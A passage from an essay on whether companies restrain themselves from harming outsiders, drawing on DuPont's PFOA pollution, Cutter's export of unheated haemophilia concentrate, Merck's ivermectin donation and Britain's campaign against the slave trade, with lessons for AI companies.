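The chemical was perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which DuPont used to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) traces what the company learned about it. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1979, the company's laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that PFOA does not break down in nature and builds up in the human body.

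In 1981 DuPont learned from its supplier, 3M, that unborn rats exposed to PFOA had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical while pregnant, and two had defects of the same kind. Seven births are too few to prove a cause, but under the company's guidelines a rate of one in five was alarming. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

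In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and other places around the plant. The samples contained PFOA. That May, the heads of nine business units met scientific and legal staff at headquarters to choose between three options:

- Stop using PFOA, which the medical and legal departments favoured.
- Keep using it and install equipment to reduce the pollution.
- Keep using it without reducing the pollution.

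They kept using it without reducing the pollution, and DuPont went on to more than double production.

The executives may not have understood how dangerous this was. According to a memo about the meeting, everyone agreed that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. The memo left out key facts that DuPont's scientists knew. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. But the company also deliberately avoided learning more. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving written evidence about PFOA.

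DuPont took better care of its staff than of its neighbours. It had already set strict exposure limits for employees, and the executives at the meeting heard that staff were within them. The memo contains no such assurance about the people drinking the water. Those people were outsiders, and most had never heard of PFOA. Some employees lived nearby and drank the same water, but they still did not speak out. One later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family."

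### Why pollution could pay

Shapira and Zingales asked whether a company that cared only about its shareholders would have made the same choice. Giving up PFOA would have been expensive, since it promised future profits worth about $1.1 billion in 1984. But DuPont could have kept those profits and burned its waste in an incinerator, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. In 1984 terms, the total was $18.8 million. A selfish company would go without the incinerator if:

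C > π(L + R)

Here C is the cost of the incinerator, π is the chance that somebody will detect and punish the pollution, L is the legal penalty, and R is the loss from a damaged reputation.

Shapira and Zingales set R to zero at first and assumed that the executives correctly foresaw the legal penalties. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, mostly in two stages. In 2005 it agreed to pay roughly $474 million, including the cost of a health study and medical monitoring. In 2017 it paid $670 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits.

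A distant payment costs less than an immediate one because the company can invest the money in the meantime. In 1984 a safe investment earned about 9.8 percent a year. At that rate, $67 million would have grown to $474 million by 2005, and $31 million would have grown to $670 million by 2017. So to a manager in 1984, all the penalties together were worth only about $100 million. The incinerator cost about 19 percent of that, so going without it made financial sense if the chance of punishment seemed below 19 percent.

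Shapira and Zingales describe this as a $1 billion penalty in 2017 shrinking to $100 million in 1984 terms. That understates the effect of delay, because a large part of the money was due in 2005. If DuPont had paid the whole $1 billion in 2017, it would have been worth about $46 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable if the chance of punishment was below about 41 percent. High interest rates also reduced the 1984 value of the penalties. At 5 percent, the actual penalties would have been worth about $300 million, and the threshold would have fallen to about 9 percent, even though the lower rate would also have raised the 1984 value of the incinerator's future running costs.

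The executives left no record of what they thought the chance was. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have looked lower than 19 percent, because regulators relied on companies to report their own dangers and many companies did not. When the government offered a partial amnesty in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 late reports, four times as many as they had submitted in the previous fifteen years.

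DuPont was also unlucky. A local farming family whose cattle had died found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies and knew where to look for evidence. He obtained frank emails from DuPont staff who had not realised that a court could demand them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. Bilott's team then spent settlement money on blood tests and interviews, which led to a study of 65,000 people. If these four events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent.

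This calculation proves less than it seems to, because almost any chain of events looks unlikely in hindsight, and another lawyer or a regulator might have caught DuPont in another way. But the executives would have needed to believe only that they had at least a four in five chance of escaping punishment.

Even slight concern for strangers would have been enough to change the decision. By a deliberately low estimate, PFOA did $369 million of damage in 1984 terms to the health of the 70,000 people most exposed to it. If the incinerator would have prevented this damage, executives with no fear of punishment should still have built it as long as they valued a stranger's dollar at about five cents. The imaginary office software company needed the same weight in its easiest case. DuPont could not have relied on the replacement argument either, since nobody else was going to contaminate the same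 wells. The executives did not have the $369 million figure in 1984, because it depends on later research, but in 1991 the company turned down a study that might have warned it.

### What happened to the people responsible

National newspapers began to cover PFOA seriously in 2003. By then, 19 of the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the news coverage for the directors and the executives who appeared in the internal documents. The only one they found mentioned in connection with the scandal was the chief medical officer, whose department had wanted to stop using the chemical.

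Other leaders kept excellent reputations. Richard Heckert was a vice chairman in 1984 and later became chief executive, and his obituary praised him as an environmental visionary. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, wrote a well-received book about sustainable business. Bank of America and Shell later cited his commitment to sustainability when they appointed him to their boards. Holliday had not made the 1984 decision, and nothing in the documents suggests that the board did either. But DuPont kept using PFOA under his leadership, and began making it when 3M stopped.

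All this fits Karpoff's finding that companies' reputations suffer little when they harm outsiders. Delay reduced the damage to reputation even further, because the people who made the decision had left before anyone could blame them. In 2015 DuPont also moved the business that had used PFOA into a separate company, Chemours, and began referring reporters' questions to it.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed unlikely to behave this way. It was rich enough to pay for precautions, had a famous name to protect and scored well on environmental ratings. Concern for others and fear of disgrace were still not enough to make it spend $19 million on precautions, so an AI company's good name is weak evidence that it will do better. But one case cannot show how often respected companies do the same.

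### The riskier medicine that Cutter sold abroad

In the 1980s Cutter, an American division of the drug company Bayer, sold a dangerous medicine in Asia and Latin America after it had begun selling a safer version at home. Unlike DuPont's neighbours, these patients lived under different governments from the company's executives. The medicine was a concentrate that helps the blood of people with haemophilia to clot. Cutter made it from the pooled plasma of 10,000 or more donors, so a few donors with HIV could contaminate a whole batch. In February 1984 American regulators approved a version that Cutter heated to kill viruses.

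According to company documents described in *2 Paths of Bayer Drug in 80's* (Bogdanich and Koli, 2003), Cutter kept making the unheated medicine until August 1984, apparently in part because it had fixed-price contracts and expected the old version to be cheaper to produce. That November it had too much left and decided to look for more buyers abroad. After the safer version went on sale, Cutter exported more than 100,000 vials of the old one, worth over $4 million. *Blood money*, a journal article about the case, argues that the company thought it had invested too much in the stock to destroy it.

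The danger became much clearer while these sales continued. In October 1984 federal scientists reported that 74 percent of haemophiliacs who had used unheated concentrate tested positive for HIV, and that heating made the virus undetectable. The following February, a Cutter task force asked, "Can we in good faith continue to ship nonheat-treated coagulation products to Japan?", and the company decided that it could. When its distributor in Hong Kong begged for the heated version in May, Cutter replied that most of it was going to the United States and Europe, but that it could spare a little for the "most vocal patients".

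Bayer insisted that Cutter had acted "responsibly, ethically and humanely", CBS News' *Bayer Sold HIV-Risky Meds* reported. Bayer said some customers doubted the new heated version, foreign governments were slow to approve it and plasma was scarce. Some of this may be true, and a haemophiliac who is bleeding can die without medicine. But Cutter had used scarce plasma to make more of the old version. An official in Taiwan said Cutter did not apply to sell the heated version there until July 1985, and one in Hong Kong said an import licence normally took a week.

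More than 100 haemophiliacs in Hong Kong and Taiwan caught HIV after using the old medicine, though nobody can tell how many were infected after February 1984. Shapira and Zingales put the value of a life in 1984 at $3.6 million, so even ten deaths would represent a loss of $36 million, nine times Cutter's revenue from the exports.

These patients used Cutter's product, so they were not outsiders. They could in principle have switched to another supplier, but they did not know they needed to. Shen Ming-ching, who ran Taiwan's largest haemophilia clinic, was not certain that heating killed the virus until he attended an American conference in July 1985. He went home and immediately insisted that Taiwan stop importing the unheated concentrate. An AI company could exploit similar ignorance by giving American customers a model with better safeguards while still selling an older one elsewhere.

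In May 1985 a senior American regulator finally ordered Cutter and its competitors to stop the exports, and shipments ended in July. But by Cutter's account, he also wanted the problem "quietly solved" without alerting Congress, doctors or the public.

### How decent people excused the harm

Moral disengagement, which some of Armstrong's role-players also showed, could explain what these companies did without assuming that they employed unusually callous people. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (White, Bandura and Bero, 2009) looked for signs of it in internal documents and public statements from four industries: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic), and the industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. All four used every form of moral disengagement in the study except one.

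The table gives examples from the history of these industries and from DuPont and Cutter, with similar arguments that an AI developer might use.

| Way of excusing harm | Example | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a worthy purpose | In 1925 an oil executive called leaded petrol an "apparent gift of God" | Our system will cure diseases |
| Dispute the harm | In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product" | Nobody can prove that AI caused these job losses |
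| Disparage critics | In 1983 Cutter complained of an "irrational response" to AIDS | Our critics want censorship |
| Blame the victims | In the 1950s the lead industry blamed slum parents for poisoned children | The clerks should have retrained |
| Shift responsibility | DuPont referred questions about PFOA to Chemours | The bank dismissed them, not us |

White and colleagues coded what people wrote, which does not prove that the writers believed it or acted because of it. A tobacco executive may have disputed the link with cancer to persuade the public rather than to ease his own conscience. An excuse can also be a good argument. AI may well help to cure diseases, and a company that says so is not necessarily deceiving itself. One way to check for self-deception is to see whether the company would change course if the argument turned out to be wrong. DuPont's executives had little chance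 of learning whether their own argument was wrong, because they had put off the study.

Organisations can make such excuses easier to believe. Fida and colleagues (2024) argue in *The suspension of morality in organisations* that researchers have focused too much on individuals and neglected the social processes that encourage unethical conduct. DuPont's scientists knew about the animal tests and its managers knew about the profits, and Bilott himself concluded that no single person or decision was responsible for the PFOA in people's blood.

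### The drug that Merck gave away

Companies sometimes make sacrifices for strangers. The best-known example in the drug industry is Merck's donation of ivermectin, which treats river blindness. Blackflies spread the parasitic worm that causes the disease, mostly in poor African villages near fast-flowing rivers. Merck had developed ivermectin for livestock, and its scientist William Campbell suggested that it might also work in people. Trials that began in Senegal in 1981 showed that it did.

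The people who needed the drug could not afford it, and Merck failed to persuade governments and aid agencies to buy it for them. In October 1987 its chief executive, Roy Vagelos, announced that the company would give away as much as people needed for as long as they needed it. Merck has kept that promise for almost four decades and donated billions of treatments. The World Health Organization has confirmed that river blindness transmission has ended in several countries, including Colombia, Mexico and Niger.

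The donation cost Merck less than its size suggests. Merck valued its tablets at $1.50 each, which would make 2.5 billion of them worth $3.75 billion, but they cost far less to make. American companies can also deduct part of the value of donated medicine from their taxable income. Merck was already earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year from ivermectin as a treatment for animals. Most importantly, the company gave up hardly any sales, because the villagers would never have bought the drug.

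Merck also benefited from the decision. Vagelos said it helped the company recruit good scientists, and he liked to point out that an earlier gift of medicine to Japan had been good for Merck's business there. These benefits alone were too uncertain to explain an open-ended promise. Concern for the patients probably did matter, especially to the scientists who had pressed for the human trials, but Merck did not have to give up a large profit to act on it.

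Under Roy Vagelos, Merck decided in 1987 to give away its drug for river blindness, but it might not have been as willing to give up a profitable drug that harmed patients. In 2004, after Vagelos had retired, the company withdrew its profitable painkiller Vioxx when a clinical trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Critics accused Merck of having played down warning signs for years, and it later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits without admitting fault. An AI company that gives free software to clinics in poor countries may likewise be sincere, but the gift is weak evidence that it would cancel a profitable product that harmed people there.

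### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the most expensive known sacrifice for strangers, though it was made by a country rather than a company. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic, and Britain's colonies grew over half the world's sugar with slave labour. Parliament still banned the British slave trade in 1807, and Britain spent the next sixty years trying to make other countries end theirs.

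*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. The same share of the American economy today would be roughly $500 billion a year. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly sailors and soldiers who caught diseases in West Africa. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy accounted for only about 0.05 percent of national income. Most of the cost came from lost business and higher sugar prices, so the total depends on uncertain assumptions about how much Britain would have earned if the trade had continued.

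British slave traders and plantation owners gave up the business because other citizens forced them to, not out of concern for the people they enslaved. In Sheffield, 769 metalworkers asked for a ban on the slave trade in 1789, even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1791 and 1792, campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, at a time when few Britons could vote. The government later paid the planters £20 million for freeing the people they held, so taxpayers bore much of the cost of emancipation.

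Public concern also depended on political luck to succeed. Only about thirty members of the House of Commons reliably supported abolishing the slave trade on religious grounds. Abolition passed in 1807 partly because conservatives saw it as a safer concession to public opinion than widening the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Protestants outside the Church of England made up about a fifth of voters and often held the balance between the main parties. This let them demand that governments free the slaves and keep the patrols going.

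For decades, events seemed to support the replacement argument. After Britain left the slave trade, traders from other countries took over its business, and ships changed flags to escape British patrols. Between 1811 and 1850, the trade carried an average of 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic. But unlike a company that withdraws from a market, Britain could bribe and threaten those who stayed.

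Historians disagree about how much the patrols achieved. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols freed some 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. Brazil's own law of 1850 made a bigger difference. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 percent of the trade, but they include countries that Britain pressured into acting, such as Brazil. Similarly, a law that restrains AI companies in one country may do little until other countries adopt it, and pressure from a powerful country can speed that up.

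The campaigners, too, had motives besides altruism. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, attributes the end of the trade to people who considered it an unconscionable violation of human rights. Kaufmann and Pape point out that most Britons had thought slavery immoral for years without acting against it. In their view, the most committed campaigners acted because they believed slavery was part of a wider corruption at home, for which God would punish England. Their religion gave them a personal stake in the treatment of people thousands of miles away. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since Gwee and Tan found that members of Parliament voted to keep paying for the patrols mainly out of moral principle.

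### What the historical record leaves out

Historians know about DuPont and Cutter because victims sued and courts forced the companies to hand over documents. A chemical company that quietly abandoned a dangerous product would have had no victims and no trial, and any record of the decision might have been thrown away. A collection of scandals therefore makes companies in general look worse than they are.

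The record also leaves out harm that nobody discovered. Suppose 100 companies each learn that one of their products is poisoning strangers. If 80 stop and 20 carry on, and a quarter of those 20 get caught, the public hears about five scandals. If only 20 stop and 80 carry on, but one in sixteen of those 80 gets caught, the public also hears about five, even though restraint is a quarter as common.

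Researchers make the problem worse when they deliberately choose unusual cases. Shapira and Zingales picked a company that seemed unlikely to misbehave, and Kaufmann and Pape picked the costliest moral campaign they could find. Such cases can show what is possible and how it happens. DuPont's documents, for example, show how delay can make harm profitable, regardless of how many other companies behaved well. But nobody can use these cases to estimate the chance that an AI company will restrain itself. That would require following many companies from the moment they learned of a danger, including those that never became famous.

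### Where AI companies are different

AI companies work much faster than chemical companies, and the consequences can come faster too. DuPont paid its largest penalty 33 years after it decided to keep polluting, whereas governments began to act within weeks when Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Fast consequences should encourage restraint, because the people responsible still have their jobs and reputations to lose. If DuPont had expected to pay $1 billion after three years, the penalty would have been worth about $755 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been worthwhile at any chance of punishment above 2.5 percent. But speed also gives outsiders less time to prevent harm. DuPont had almost three decades after 1984 to change its mind, while a company that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back. Some harms from AI, such as a gradual loss of political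 control, could still take longer than an executive's career.

The effects of AI are often easier to see than a chemical in tap water. Anyone could look at Grok's images, and clerks know when they have lost their jobs. That should make it harder for companies to hide what they are doing, but the cause of a harm may be much harder to establish. An employer who dismisses a hundred clerks can blame a weak economy, and no equivalent of a blood test can show which of them lost their jobs to AI. Surveillance and military work may also be secret, so the people it harms might know as little as DuPont's neighbours did.

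Only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, which makes them easier to watch and regulate than thousands of small producers and gives each one more influence over what happens. Concentration can also protect a company from criticism. DuPont was one of the largest employers around its West Virginia plant, and local newspapers depended on its advertising. At church, people shunned the farming family that sued the company. A state official who had signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consultants DuPont hired to carry out the agreement. AI companies could gain similar influence over whole countries that rely on their technology. A large market share also doesn't guarantee that restraint will work. Britain had about half of the slave trade when it withdrew, and others replaced it.

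AI leaders also talk openly about the danger of what they are building, whereas DuPont and Cutter played it down. Bilott had to search through more than 690,000 documents to prove what DuPont knew. A critic of Anthropic or OpenAI can quote the chief executive, who could hardly claim later to have been unaware of the danger. But an open warning can protect the company that gives it. Investors who have read in Anthropic's filing that AI might cause human extinction cannot easily complain that the company misled them about the risk. People may also get used to hearing such warnings, and general warnings give the people at risk little to act on. When Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, he did not say which products would replace which workers, or when.
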